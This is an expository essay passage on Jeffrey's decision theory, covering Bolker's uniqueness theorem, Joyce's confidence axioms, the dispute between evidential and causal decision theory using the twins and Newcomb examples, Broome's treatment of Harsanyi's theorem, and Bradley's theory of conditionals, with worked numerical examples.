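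Bolker's theorem needs an atomless algebra, so seven propositions are too few for it, and many other numbers would fit such a short ranking. But if we keep dividing the three cases, for instance by the results of coin tosses, the transformation still works however many propositions the applicant ranks. The new probabilities add up because P and v both do, and they are positive because P′(p) is P(p) multiplied by the positive factor c Des(p) + 1. The order stays the same because a higher Des always gives a higher Des′. The harder part of the theorem is proving that no other changes are possible.

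If every part of each case is as good as the whole, then c can be anything between −0.5 and 1, and the probability of the job can be anything between 0 and 0.75. The waiting list always has probability 0.25, because it is exactly as good as the certain proposition and so has v = 0. The applicant's preferences therefore determine exact probabilities for propositions that are neither good news nor bad, such as "this coin lands heads" if she doesn't care how it lands, but not for the letter she is worried about.

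### Why the preferences don't settle it

Bolker and Jeffrey explained this freedom by the kinds of prospect their agent ranks. Other theories use more preferences, because they let us attach any outcome to any probability or state. A single von Neumann–Morgenstern lottery would distinguish the two descriptions of the applicant. An even chance of the job or rejection is worth (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 on the original numbers, so she would prefer it to the waiting list. On the new numbers it is worth (1.11 − 1.67)/2, or about −0.28, so she would prefer the waiting list.

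Jeffrey's theory contains no such lottery. The closest equivalent is a proposition such as "she gets the job, or she is rejected and this coin lands heads". On the original numbers, the two parts of this proposition each have a probability of 0.25, so it is an even mixture with a desirability of 0.5. On the new numbers, they have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, so the first is three times as probable as the second, and the mixture has a desirability of about 0.42. Both sets of numbers put the mixture above the waiting list, and her ranking doesn't determine whether it is even.

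Offering her a bet on the letter would not settle her probabilities. Suppose there is also a raffle that she has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the letter says. Winning adds 0.5 to the value of any letter, and losing subtracts 0.5. She can then rank propositions like "she wins the raffle if she gets the job, and loses it otherwise". The transformation applies to these propositions too. With c = 0.4, her chance of winning becomes 56% if she gets the job and 67% if she is rejected. The new numbers still fit all her preferences, but they imply the odd belief that the raffle depends on the letter. We could rule them out if we knew that she considered the two independent, but we would not have inferred that belief from her preferences.

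### Unbounded desirabilities

The freedom disappears if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. Suppose c = 0.4 and a proposition p has a desirability of −3. Then c Des(p) + 1 = −0.2, which would give p a negative probability. Any positive c fails in this way if some proposition is bad enough, and any negative c fails if some proposition is good enough. If there is no limit in either direction, c has to be 0. The probabilities are then unique, and the desirabilities are unique up to positive linear transformation.

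It isn't enough for desirability to be unlimited in one direction, because, as Broome explains, we can always transform such a scale into one with limits in both directions. For example, if desirabilities have no upper limit but never come close to −1, we can let a = 1 and c = 1. A desirability of 9 then becomes 0.9, one of 99 becomes 0.99, and no desirability reaches 1. So a scale without an upper limit doesn't show that the agent wants anything extremely strongly.

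Joyce thinks we have compelling reasons, including a version of the St Petersburg game with prizes in utility, never to have preferences that are unbounded in both directions. He therefore expects non-uniqueness to be the normal case. The St Petersburg reason is weaker within Jeffrey's theory, where nobody can construct such a gamble. It is also hard to know when the exception applies. An agent whose preferences are unbounded in both directions has no best or worst prospect, but an agent with bounded preferences may have none either. Jeffrey gave a condition that exactly separates the two cases, but Broome finds it intuitively opaque.

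### Is this a defect?

This non-uniqueness is a defect for anyone who wants to infer beliefs from choices alone. Economists have traditionally doubted claims about someone's beliefs and desires that go beyond her preferences, because they think only preferences show directly in behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that this may be one of the main reasons they have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. When Bolker's theorem leaves more than one probability function, any two of them disagree about which of some pair of propositions is more probable, as well as about exact numbers. This follows from the mathematician Cesáreo Villegas's 1964 proof that two different probability functions on an atomless algebra can't put all its propositions in the same order.

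Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right to leave beliefs open. If a rational person held only the beliefs that her preferences determined, she could compare the probabilities of very good and very bad things only if she felt strongly enough about them. Joyce finds this absurd, and gives the example of a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire but can still think some events unlikely and treat one thing as evidence for another.

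The applicant's case shows how strange the dependence would be. Suppose we refine her ranking to include some very improbable triumphs and disasters, with desirabilities of 100 and −100, without changing the overall figures for the three letters. Now c must lie between −0.01 and 0.01, so the probability of the job must lie between 0.245 and 0.255. Although her opinion of her chances hasn't changed, her preferences now reveal that she thinks rejection more probable than the job, which they didn't before.

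This is a strong argument against anyone who thinks that having a belief is nothing more than having certain preferences. It is weaker against an economist who only wants evidence of beliefs, because the economist can agree that the Buddhist has beliefs and still complain that no choice would reveal them.

Joyce also doubts that rival theories do any better. He argues that to get a unique probability function, they have to assume an implausibly rich set of prospects. For any two events, there must be two prospects such that the first prospect's outcome if the first event happens is exactly as good as the second prospect's outcome if the second event happens, and likewise if the events don't happen. This is easy to arrange for two coin tosses. For the applicant, being offered the job together with one thing would have to be exactly as good as being rejected together with something else.

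Savage's uniqueness result also fails unless we assume that outcomes are equally good in every state. Bolker's theorem doesn't make that assumption, and it leaves only c undetermined. In the applicant's case, the waiting list always has a probability of 0.25, and the other two letters always share the remaining 0.75. By this standard, we can learn more about beliefs from preferences in Jeffrey's theory than in Savage's.

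Some people even count this freedom as an advantage. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *probability is real and value is complex*, represents each preference structure as a set of two-dimensional vectors that we can rotate without changing the ranking. One contributor thinks this reflects the "wiggle room" between probability and preference in real life. But the freedom in Bolker's theorem isn't vagueness in the agent's mind. The applicant may be quite sure that her chance of the job is 25%, even though her preferences are also compatible with 45%.

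### Adding axioms for belief

This freedom is also a problem for anyone who, like Ramsey and Savage, hopes to show from preferences alone that rational beliefs obey the laws of probability. Bolker's theorem proves that some probability function fits the agent's preferences, but not that her actual beliefs match one. We could add a coherence condition: if every probability function that fits her preferences makes p more probable than q, then she must be more confident of p than of q. The applicant would then have to be more confident that a fair coin will land heads than that she will be put on the waiting list, because every function that fits her preferences gives these probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25.

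But her preferences don't settle whether the job is more probable than rejection, so the coherence condition doesn't apply to that comparison. As Joyce points out, she could then think the job more probable than rejection and "no job" more probable than "no rejection". This violates the laws of probability, but neither the preference axioms nor the coherence condition.

Joyce solves this by adding axioms about belief itself. The agent has two rankings, one of how much she wants each proposition to be true and one of how confident she is that it is true. The confidence ranking must be complete, transitive and additive, like the ordering of events that Savage derived from bets, and must put the certain proposition above the impossible one. It must also be continuous, meaning that if she is at least as confident of q as of "p₁ or p₂ or … or pₙ" for every n, she must be at least as confident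 of q as of the whole infinite disjunction. She must also be able to divide any proposition she finds more probable than the impossible one into less probable parts that are still more probable than the impossible one.

Villegas's theorem shows that exactly one probability function fits such a ranking. One of his conditions, according to *Subjective inference* (2025), is that no event is less probable than the impossible one. The paper proves that without this condition the numbers are still unique but can be negative. The confidence ranking, Bolker's axioms and the coherence condition together fix c, so the desirabilities are also unique, up to positive linear transformation.

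These axioms are demanding, because the agent must now compare every two propositions in probability as well as in value. Joyce recommends reading them in Jeffrey's spirit, as requiring only that she be able to fill the gaps in her opinions without contradicting herself. The axioms also need a defence of their own, because we can no longer argue that a rational person's preferences commit her to them. Joyce welcomes this, since he thinks obeying the laws of probability is a separate requirement of rationality.

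If someone's beliefs already obey those laws, we can find her probabilities with much less than a full confidence ranking. Only c is undetermined, so a single probability is enough, provided it concerns something she considers good or bad news. If the applicant tells us she gives the job a 25% chance, that number and her preferences determine all her other probabilities. An economist who doesn't want to rely on her report could ask her to rank more things instead. Bradley obtains the same uniqueness by adding conditionals to the propositions she ranks.

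## Can Jeffrey's desirability tell an agent what to do?

The mountaineer can rank a clear sky above a storm without being able to choose either, so a ranking of propositions is not enough to determine a choice. Jeffrey's theory describes what an agent believes and wants, but we have to add a rule for choosing between acts. In 1965 Jeffrey proposed the obvious one, which is to perform whichever available act has the highest desirability. Philosophers now call this rule evidential decision theory, because an act's desirability depends on what the act is evidence for.

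Joyce accepts Jeffrey's framework as a theory of rational belief and desire but rejects the rule of choosing the act with the highest desirability, because an act can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it.

### The twins

Broome explains the problem with an example from David Lewis. Twins, here called Anna and Beth, must each act nice or nasty. Each cares only about her own payoff.

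| | Beth acts nice | Beth acts nasty |
|---|---|---|
| Anna acts nice | 5 for Anna, 5 for Beth | 0 for Anna, 7 for Beth |
| Anna acts nasty | 7 for Anna, 0 for Beth | 1 for each |

The twins think very much alike, and Anna knows it. Suppose she is 90% confident that Beth will act as she does, whichever way that is. Then

Des(nice) = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5

Des(nasty) = 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.6

Under evidential decision theory, Anna should therefore act nice. This would hold even if the twins were much less alike, as long as she thought the chance of a match was above 7/11, or about 64%.

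A follower of Savage could treat Beth's act as a state, with a probability that doesn't depend on what Anna does. If p is the probability that Beth acts nice, acting nice is worth 5p to Anna and acting nasty is worth 7p + (1 − p) = 1 + 6p. Acting nasty is better by 1 + p, whatever p is.

Causal decision theorists think this is the right answer, and that an agent should judge her acts by what they are likely to bring about. Their argument has three premises:

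1. Anna's choice has no influence on Beth's.
2. If Beth acts nice, Anna gets 7 by acting nasty and 5 by acting nice. If Beth acts nasty, Anna gets 1 by acting nasty and nothing by acting nice.
3. If one act has a better outcome than another in every state, and the agent's choice has no influence on which state is actual, she should prefer the first act.

It follows that Anna should act nasty. The story guarantees the first two premises, so the dispute is about the third. That premise needs its clause about influence, because without the clause, the smoker who thinks smoking shortens her life would have to keep smoking. An evidential theorist can accept a weaker premise that applies only if the agent's choice is not evidence about the state. Anna's choice is evidence about Beth's, so the weaker premise doesn't apply to her.

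If a friend of Anna's knows what Beth will do, the friend will hope that Anna acts nasty, whether Beth will act nice or nasty. This supports the stronger premise. The evidential theorist can answer that if many pairs of twins play this game, those who act nice will average about 4.5 and those who act nasty about 1.6. These averages are correct, but they mostly compare people with nice twins to people with nasty ones, and everyone who acted nice would have got more by acting nasty.

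Broome reports that most people side with the causal theorist, though some philosophers accept the evidential answer. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) names Arif Ahmed, Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden among those who now lean towards evidentialism.

The problem also arises without twins. In another of Broome's examples, a worker would benefit if many people joined a union but would do better not to pay the dues himself, whatever the others do. If he thinks he is much like his colleagues, his joining is a sign that they will join too. Broome also considers a government deciding whether to expand the money supply. The public will probably predict its decision, so expansion is a sign of inflation and restraint is a sign of no change. But expansion seems better whatever the public expects. If the public expects restraint, expansion will increase employment,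 and if it expects expansion, restraint will cause a depression.

The government's choice has the same form as Newcomb's problem, which started the debate when Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent may take only a closed box, or both that box and another containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if he expected her to take only that one, and nothing otherwise. If his predictions are right 90% of the time, taking one box has a desirability of 900,000 and taking both has 101,000. But the $1 million is already in the closed box or not, and either way taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

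### Jeffrey's and Eells's replies

According to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), such examples convinced Jeffrey that the most desirable act isn't always the one to choose. He proposed that an agent look for a ratifiable act, roughly one that is still best assuming she has chosen it. Suppose Anna decides to act nice. Beth has then probably made the same decision, so Anna can expect 4.5 if she keeps to hers and 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4 if she goes back on it. If she decides to act nasty, she can expect 1.6 by keeping to her decision and only 0.5 by going back on it. Acting nasty is therefore the only ratifiable choice.

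This calculation assumes that Anna's decision is evidence about Beth but that a last-minute change of mind is not. It holds Beth's behaviour fixed and varies Anna's, as a causal theorist would do from the start. Joyce (2006) argues in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that valid arguments of this kind presuppose causal decision theory. Jeffrey came to doubt the proposal, for reasons that Joyce doesn't find compelling.

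Ellery Eells tried to show that evidential decision theory recommends the right act if the agent knows her own mind. He assumed that whatever makes Anna resemble Beth can affect a rational choice only through Anna's beliefs and desires. If Anna knows her beliefs and desires, she already has all the evidence about Beth that her act could provide. Suppose that, knowing them, she thinks Beth 30% likely to act nice. That probability is then the same whichever act Anna considers, so acting nice has a desirability of 1.5 and acting nasty has 2.8. Jeffrey defended a similar view, on which only her probabilities and desirabilities at the end of deliberation matter.

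Huttegger objects that neither of them explains where these final attitudes come from. Brian Skyrms had also shown that deliberation as they conceived it doesn't reliably make the two theories agree, even if we grant their assumptions. Huttegger offers other models of deliberation in which the theories agree in more cases, though they still conflict if the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choice.

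Another objection, from *Metatickles and ratificationism*, is that Eells's conclusion follows only if the right act is better in every state, as acting nasty is for Anna. In other problems, an agent's acts might stop being evidence about the states by the end of her deliberation, and she might still settle on the wrong act. The two theories would then agree, but only relative to probabilities that had changed while she deliberated.

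Jeffrey later took the more radical view that Newcomb problems aren't really decisions. In *Decision* he discusses the statistician R. A. Fisher's suggestion that smoking might not cause lung cancer and that one gene might incline people to both. Jeffrey imagines a smoker who thinks she has a 30% chance of carrying the bad version of the gene. Of those who carry it, 90% continue smoking and 20% get cancer. Of those who don't, 50% continue and 1% get cancer. Her probability of cancer is then about 9.3% if she continues and 2.5% if she quits, and on the utilities he gives her, quitting is more desirable by 1.8. Yet if she knew which version she had, continuing would be more desirable, by 4.2 if it was the bad one and 4.96 if it was the good one.

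Jeffrey concludes that this smoker's genes have already committed her to something like a gamble between continuing and quitting, and that she is trying to find out which gamble it is rather than choosing between the two acts. He thinks that in a real decision, an agent's probability for an act changes as she makes up her mind, while her probabilities for the states given each act stay fixed. Newcomb problems tend to specify too many of the agent's probabilities for this to be possible. For example, suppose Anna also thinks that if Beth acts nice, there is a 90% chance that she herself will. Together with her other probabilities, this implies that she is exactly 50% likely to act nice, so she can't become more confident of it as she decides.

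If we leave out the extra figure and let Anna's probability for her own act vary while she keeps the original 90% fixed, she will become more confident that Beth will act nice as she decides to act nice herself. By Jeffrey's test, she is then treating her own act as a cause of Beth's, which contradicts the story.

Joyce replies that Jeffrey underestimates how much control an agent has over her beliefs about what she is about to do. Because those beliefs are closely tied to the immediate causes of her act, deciding to act gives her new evidence that can outweigh any earlier correlation. She can therefore see her choice as free, and the problem remains. Jeffrey's view is also hard to apply to Broome's everyday cases. The worker knows that he resembles his colleagues, but he still has to decide whether to fill in the form.

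### A causal rule in Jeffrey's framework

We can reject Jeffrey's rule and keep his framework. Both sides can agree that an agent should choose the act A for which this sum is highest:

P_A(S₁) × U(A, S₁) + P_A(S₂) × U(A, S₂) + …

Here P_A(S₁) is the probability of state S₁ supposing that she does A, and U(A, S₁) is how good it would be to do A in that state. The two theories differ over what it means to suppose that she does A.

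An evidential theorist supposes it as if she had learned it, so P_A(S) is just the probability of S given A. A causal theorist asks what would happen if she did A. One way to calculate this is Lewis's method of imaging, which moves the probability of each possible world to the most similar world in which she does A. Suppose Anna thinks she is equally likely to act nice or nasty:

| | Probability now | Given that Anna acts nice | If Anna were to act nice |
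|---|---|---|---|
| Both act nice | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Anna nice, Beth nasty | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Anna nasty, Beth nice | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Both act nasty | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

To suppose that Anna acts nice, the evidential theorist deletes the last two rows and doubles the probabilities in the others so that they add up to 1. The causal theorist instead changes Anna's act in the last two rows and leaves Beth's alone, so the 0.05 in the third row moves to the first and the 0.45 in the fourth moves to the second. Acting nice is then worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The same method gives 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4 for acting nasty, which is better by 1.5, or 1 + p with p = 0.5.

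The formula reduces to Savage's if supposing an act never changes the probability of a state and each act leads to a definite outcome in each state. Lewis's version of causal decision theory meets the first condition by using states that describe how everything relevant depends on the agent's acts. The smoker's table in Savage's theory met it the same way, with states that described how her body reacts to tobacco.

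Joyce argues that causal theorists still need Jeffrey. Their rule should also be partition invariant, and Joyce shows that calculating U(A, S) with Jeffrey's formula ensures this when P_A replaces the agent's ordinary probabilities. On his view, both theories use Jeffrey's account of value and disagree only about which supposition an agent should make when she evaluates an act.

In *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, Bradley (2022) credits Joyce with persuading him that causal decision theory is correct. They discuss someone choosing between birdwatching and surfing who doesn't know whether her friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. Both think she should weight the value of each combination of activity and equipment by its probability on the supposition that she chooses that activity, but they disagree about how to measure desires under a supposition.

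The causal rule needs more information than Jeffrey's. His rule only needs the agent's ranking of her acts, so it doesn't matter that Bolker's theorem leaves her probabilities open. For the causal rule it can matter. Suppose someone may accept or decline a bet that pays 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails, and declining is worth 0. If she gives each of the four combinations of act and toss a probability of 1/4, both rules are indifferent between the acts. Now apply Bolker's transformation with a = 1 and c = 0.5:

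| | P | Des | P′ | Des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, heads | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Accept, tails | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Decline, heads | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Decline, tails | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Accepting still has a desirability of 0, because heads is now three times as probable as tails given that she accepts. But the overall probability of heads is only 0.625. If her choice can't influence the coin, the causal value of accepting is 0.625 × 0.67 − 0.375 × 2, or about −0.33, so she should decline. The same preferences among propositions can therefore lead to different causal advice. To apply the rule, we need to know her actual probabilities and what she thinks her acts can influence. Jeffrey hoped to analyse these causal beliefs using ordinary conditional probabilities, but Joyce thinks this is impossible.

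### Can an agent predict her own choice?

The calculations above give Anna a probability for her own act. The philosopher Isaac Levi thinks she shouldn't have one while she deliberates. His argument, which he restates in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), relies on the traditional link between probabilities and bets.

Suppose an agent can walk, which is worth 10 to her, or take the bus, which is worth 6. We offer her a bet that costs 0.95 and pays 1 if she walks. She does best to accept the bet and walk, which is worth 10.05. The same is true at any price below 1, so her fair price for the bet is 1. If fair prices measure probabilities, she must be certain that she will walk. Levi holds that an act isn't available to an agent who is certain she won't do it. Walking would then be her only available act, and a rule of rational choice would have no options to rule out. To avoid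 this result, he gives up probabilities for the acts an agent is choosing between. He allows that she could have them without contradicting herself, but thinks they would be useless for deciding.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz replies that wanting to walk and bet is different from wanting to bet. He gives the example of a motorist behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve and accelerate, but who won't want to accelerate if she doubts that she will swerve. Likewise, an agent who doubts that she will walk has a reason not to pay the full price for the bet. Levi answers that if she controls both choices, she can't have such doubts, and if she doesn't control them, she isn't deliberating about them.

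Levi's argument shows that bets are a bad way to measure an agent's probabilities for her own acts, because offering a bet on an act gives her a new reason to perform it. Rabinowicz concedes this but concludes only that the link between belief and betting is looser than Levi assumes. He also thinks these probabilities can be useful. An agent might spend less time considering an act she thinks she is unlikely to choose. Or she might believe that Death is probably waiting for her in whichever of two cities she visits. The more she leans towards one city, the more attractive the other becomes, and we need her changing probabilities to explain why she can't settle.

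Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, also blames a flawed model of how to measure belief, and adds that causal decision theory doesn't require agents to predict their own acts. Hajek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, defends such predictions too. Liu and Price think Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about what words like "belief" and "prediction" mean.

Accepting Levi's view would require moderate changes to Jeffrey's theory. His formula for an act uses only probabilities given the act, and Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could have these without a probability for the act itself. But Bolker's axioms would have to be weaker, since they give her a probability for every proposition she ranks. She would also lose some probabilities for things other than her own acts. Suppose Anna is 50% confident that Beth will act nice, 90% confident given that Anna acts nice herself,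 and 10% confident given that Anna acts nasty. Then Anna must be 50% confident that she will act nice herself. So if she can't have a probability for her own act, she can't have one for Beth's either. She could still reason that acting nasty is better whatever Beth does, but in a problem where neither act is always better, a causal theorist would need the missing probability.

### Valuation and Harsanyi's theorem

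Broome thinks Anna should act nasty, but he doesn't abandon desirability for that reason. If she learned she was going to act nice, she would be right to be pleased, because Beth would probably act nice too. In a natural sense, it would be better for her if she acted nice, even though she ought not to. Broome therefore treats Jeffrey's theory as a theory of valuation, which measures how good it would be for something to be true, and leaves decisions to a causal theory. This answers the objection by giving up Jeffrey's original rule. Valuations must eventually help with decisions, but they can do so indirectly, as when a government works out how good various prospects would be for its citizens before deciding what to do.

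Broome applies this reading to a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose each person's preferences obey expected utility theory, and so do the preferences we attribute to society. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two prospects if everyone is, and prefers one if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Harsanyi proved that we can then represent society's preferences by adding up individual utilities. He assumed that everyone knows the probabilities. Later proofs let people assign their own probabilities, but show that the theorem's conditions can hold only if those probabilities agree.

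The twins' case shows why valuation suits this theorem. If Anna acts nice, Beth can expect 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 7 = 5.2, and if Anna acts nasty, Beth can expect only 0.9. Both twins would therefore welcome the news that Anna will act nice, and society should rank it higher too. Savage's theory doesn't allow this comparison. To give both twins preferences over the same prospects, it would need states that neither twin influences, and the prospects would have to be their joint acts, so the twins could no longer both rank "Anna acts nice".

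Broome proves Harsanyi's theorem in Jeffrey's framework, but he needs two strong extra assumptions. The first is that, for every person and every prospect, some other prospect is exactly as good for that person and neutral for everyone else, meaning that everyone else ranks it level with a proposition certain to be true. This is implausible for something like a nuclear war, because few things could be as bad for one person and neutral for everyone else. The second is that everyone's desirabilities are unbounded in both directions, which removes the freedom in Bolker's uniqueness theorem. Together these assumptions force everyone's probabilities to agree. Broome gives counterexamples showing that neither is enough alone.

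If we assume that the probabilities agree, a much weaker condition is enough, namely that for each person some prospect is neutral for everyone else but not for her. Broome is more confident of a version of the theorem that concerns what is good for people rather than what they prefer, because he thinks judgements about the goodness of uncertain prospects presuppose shared probabilities.

He had expected the theorem to be easier to prove in Jeffrey's framework, since more utility functions fit each person's preferences and there are more ways to add them up. It turned out to be harder. This made him suspect that other versions of the theorem work partly because they require preferences over causally impossible gambles, which fix each person's utilities more tightly. Society's preferences may have to be represented by a sum of individual utilities only because we require them to cover gambles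 that nobody could face.

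## How does Bradley bring the other theories inside Jeffrey's?

Jeffrey's agent builds new prospects with "and", "or" and "not". Bradley adds "if", so that the agent can also rank conditional propositions, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip to the seaside will be cancelled". Bradley argues that Savage's and Jeffrey's theories are then no longer rivals, because they apply to different propositions that the same agent can rank together.

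In one of Bradley's examples, someone has an appointment to keep. If she walks, she will be a little late. If she takes the bus, she will be early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic. Savage would describe taking the bus as a function that assigns an outcome to each kind of traffic. Bradley describes it as the proposition "if the traffic is heavy I arrive very late, and if it is light I arrive early". The "if" parts give the states and the other parts give the outcomes. We can write Ramsey's gambles and any Savage act with finitely many outcomes in this way.

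### What a conditional is worth

Bradley's formula for the probability of a conditional is

P(if A, then B) = P(B given A)

Someone who is 80% confident that she will be late given heavy traffic should be 80% confident that if the traffic is heavy, she will be late. Philosophers call this principle Adams's Thesis, after Ernest Adams. Bradley's *Conditionals and the Ramsey Test* (2017) starts from an older version of the idea in a footnote by Ramsey. Ramsey wrote that when two people argue about whether q will happen if p does, they add p hypothetically to what they know and then argue about q.

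The formula for desirability is

Des(if A, then B) = P(A) × Des(B given A)

where Des(B given A) = Des(A and B) − Des(A). This difference measures how much better or worse B would make things if A were true. We multiply it by P(A) because a conditional matters less if its "if" part is unlikely to be true. As before, a proposition that is certain to be true has a desirability of 0.

Suppose heavy traffic has a probability of 0.5. Arriving very late by bus is worth −2, arriving early is worth 1, and walking is worth −1 in any traffic. These are Bradley's numbers. We also need the desirability of each kind of traffic, which depends on everything that might happen in it, including a lift from a friend. Say that heavy traffic is worth −0.6 and light traffic 0.6. Then

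Des(if heavy, very late) = 0.5 × (−2 + 0.6) = −0.7

Des(if light, early) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2

Bradley adds a rule for joining conditionals with "and". If exactly one of their "if" parts must be true, the desirability of the whole is the sum of the conditionals' desirabilities. The bus therefore has a desirability of −0.7 + 0.2 = −0.5, and the same method gives −1 for walking. She should take the bus, as she should whenever the probability of heavy traffic is below 2/3.

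### From conditionals to Savage's formula

The values of the traffic made no difference to the result, because −2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 is also −0.5. We can prove this for any act with two states, S₁ and S₂, and outcomes O₁ and O₂:

1. Describe the act as "if S₁, then O₁, and if S₂, then O₂". This assumes that each state leads to one definite outcome.
2. By the rule for joining conditionals, the act's desirability is Des(if S₁, then O₁) + Des(if S₂, then O₂).
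3. By the formula for conditionals, this equals P(S₁)[Des(S₁ and O₁) − Des(S₁)] + P(S₂)[Des(S₂ and O₂) − Des(S₂)].
4. By Jeffrey's formula, P(S₁)Des(S₁) + P(S₂)Des(S₂) is the desirability of "S₁ or S₂". This is certain to be true, so the sum is 0 and those terms drop out. What remains is P(S₁)Des(S₁ and O₁) + P(S₂)Des(S₂ and O₂).
5. Assume that each outcome is equally good in every state. We can then write u(O₁) for Des(S₁ and O₁) and u(O₂) for Des(S₂ and O₂), which gives Savage's formula, P(S₁)u(O₁) + P(S₂)u(O₂).

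Without state-independence, the derivation stops at step 4, with a formula that lets the value of an outcome vary with the state. That formula can represent the buyer of health insurance, who values money differently when she is ill. The rule in step 2 is also a substantive assumption. It prevents the value of an outcome from depending on what would have happened in the other state, which people seem to care about in Allais's case.

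Savage also assumed that the states don't depend on the agent's choice. The derivation doesn't use this assumption, but we need it to apply the result to an ordinary act such as "I take the bus". In the twins example, for instance, Jeffrey's theory makes "Anna acts nice" more desirable than "Anna acts nasty", by 4.5 to 1.6. But if Anna thinks Beth is equally likely to act nice or nasty, the formula in step 4 gives "if Beth acts nice, Anna acts nice, and if Beth acts nasty, Anna acts nice" a value of 2.5, and the corresponding proposition for Anna acting nasty a value of 4. These are the values we got from Lewis's method of imaging.

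This is consistent because the two propositions are different. "Anna acts nice" describes only what she actually does. The conjunction also requires that she would act the same way whatever Beth does, so it can't be evidence about Beth. The philosopher Seamus Bradley remarks in a review of Richard Bradley's book that evidential and causal theorists can restate their dispute as one about what an act is. If Anna's act were no evidence about Beth's, the two descriptions of it would have the same value.

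But replacing acts with conditionals is not enough to produce causal decision theory. The formula in step 4 uses the overall probabilities of the states, so the smoker still needs states that her choice doesn't affect.

### Probabilities from preferences alone

Bradley (1998), in *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals*, proved that a rational ranking of conditional and ordinary sentences determines a unique probability function and a desirability function that is unique up to positive linear transformation. His 2007 theorem reaches the same conclusion in a different way, and derives the formulas above from axioms about preference.

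These include completeness, transitivity and Jeffrey's averaging axiom. Bradley adds three axioms about conditionals:

- **Independence:** if two acts both include "if the traffic is light, I arrive early", the agent ranks them by what they promise in heavy traffic. This is a version of the sure-thing principle.
- **Preference for conditionals:** she prefers "if it is hot, I drink lemonade" to "if it is hot, I drink cocoa" exactly when she prefers "it is hot and I drink lemonade" to "it is hot and I drink cocoa". She can have the opposite preference in cold weather.
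- **Averaging conditionals:** "if I go out, then I drink lemonade if it is hot and cocoa if it isn't" ranks between "if I go out, it is hot and I drink lemonade" and "if I go out, it isn't hot and I drink cocoa".

To measure desirability, Bradley borrows Ramsey's neutral propositions, such as "this fair coin lands heads". Suppose an agent is indifferent between "if heads, α, and if tails, β" and "if heads, γ, and if tails, nothing new". Then γ must be worth as much as α and β together. For example, if α is worth 2 and β is worth 3, γ must be worth 5, because both gambles then average 2.5. Once we can add values in this way, we can use a standard theorem of measurement to assign numbers to them.

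Her probability for A is then the desirability of "if A, then B" divided by the difference that B makes when A is true. On the bus, "if traffic is heavy, then very late" has a desirability of −0.7, and being very late makes a difference of −1.4 when traffic is heavy, so her probability for heavy traffic is 0.5.

This settles the case of the applicant, whose preferences among ordinary propositions fitted both a 25% and a 45% chance of the job. Winning a raffle was worth an extra 0.5 to her, whatever her letter said. Suppose we ask her to compare "if I get the job, I win the raffle" with "if two fair coins both land heads, I win the raffle". On the original numbers, both are worth 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so she is indifferent. On the transformed numbers, the job conditional is worth 0.45 × (1.25 − 1.11), or about 0.06, and the coin conditional is worth 0.25 × 0.42, or about 0.10, so she would prefer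 the coin conditional.

Bradley's method allows an outcome to be better in some states than in others. In Savage's theory, we could change someone's probability of good health and rescale her utilities in each state without changing her preferences. Bradley's agent also ranks "I am well and have £30,000" against "I am ill and have £30,000", so rescaling would change some of her preferences. The proof also doesn't need Savage's P4 or Bolker's impartiality axiom, which Bradley thinks we can justify only by appealing to expected utility.

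Bradley concedes that multiplying Des(B given A) by a number in the formula for conditionals is more a choice of format than a requirement of rationality. He also doubts that we can interpret preferences among conditionals as choices, because an agent's behaviour reflects them only indirectly. An economist who disliked Joyce's use of a separate confidence ranking may therefore dislike conditionals almost as much. The philosophers Philippe Mongin and Jean Baccelli complained that Bradley's book relies on Joyce's theorem to recover Savage's theory, and so treats both belief and preference as basic. Bradley answers that his 2007 theorem would recover Savage's theory from preferences alone.

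### Lotteries as propositions about chances

To recover von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, Bradley lets the agent rank propositions about objective chances. Let L be the proposition that our traveller has a 3/4 chance of going to Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of going to Amsterdam. Jeffrey's formula gives

Des(L) = P(Cardiff given L) × Des(Cardiff and L) + P(Amsterdam given L) × Des(Amsterdam and L)

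We need two assumptions to turn this into an expected utility. One is the Principal Principle, which comes from David Lewis and requires her to match her degrees of belief to the chances when she knows them. This makes P(Cardiff given L) equal to 3/4. The other is Chance Neutrality, which requires her not to care what the chance of something was once she knows whether it happened. This makes Des(Cardiff and L) equal to Des(Cardiff). With the same steps for Amsterdam, we get

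Des(L) = 3/4 × Des(Cardiff) + 1/4 × Des(Amsterdam)

This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's formula. Stefansson and Bradley (2015), in *How valuable are chances?*, call it Linearity and prove that the Principal Principle and Chance Neutrality together imply it. They think rationality requires the Principal Principle but not Linearity, so they conclude that rationality doesn't require Chance Neutrality either.

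Fairness is a good reason to doubt Chance Neutrality. In Seamus Bradley's example, someone prefers that Alice win some sweets in a fair coin toss rather than be given them. Suppose a parent assigns a value of 4 to giving the sweets to either Alice or Ben, but a value of 5 to either child winning them in a fair toss. The toss is then worth 5, although it is an even lottery between two prizes worth 4 each. The parent could describe the prize as "Alice wins the sweets in a fair toss", but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory would then require a lottery that yields this prize for certain, which is contradictory. Richard Bradley adds that people value success partly because it was not guaranteed.

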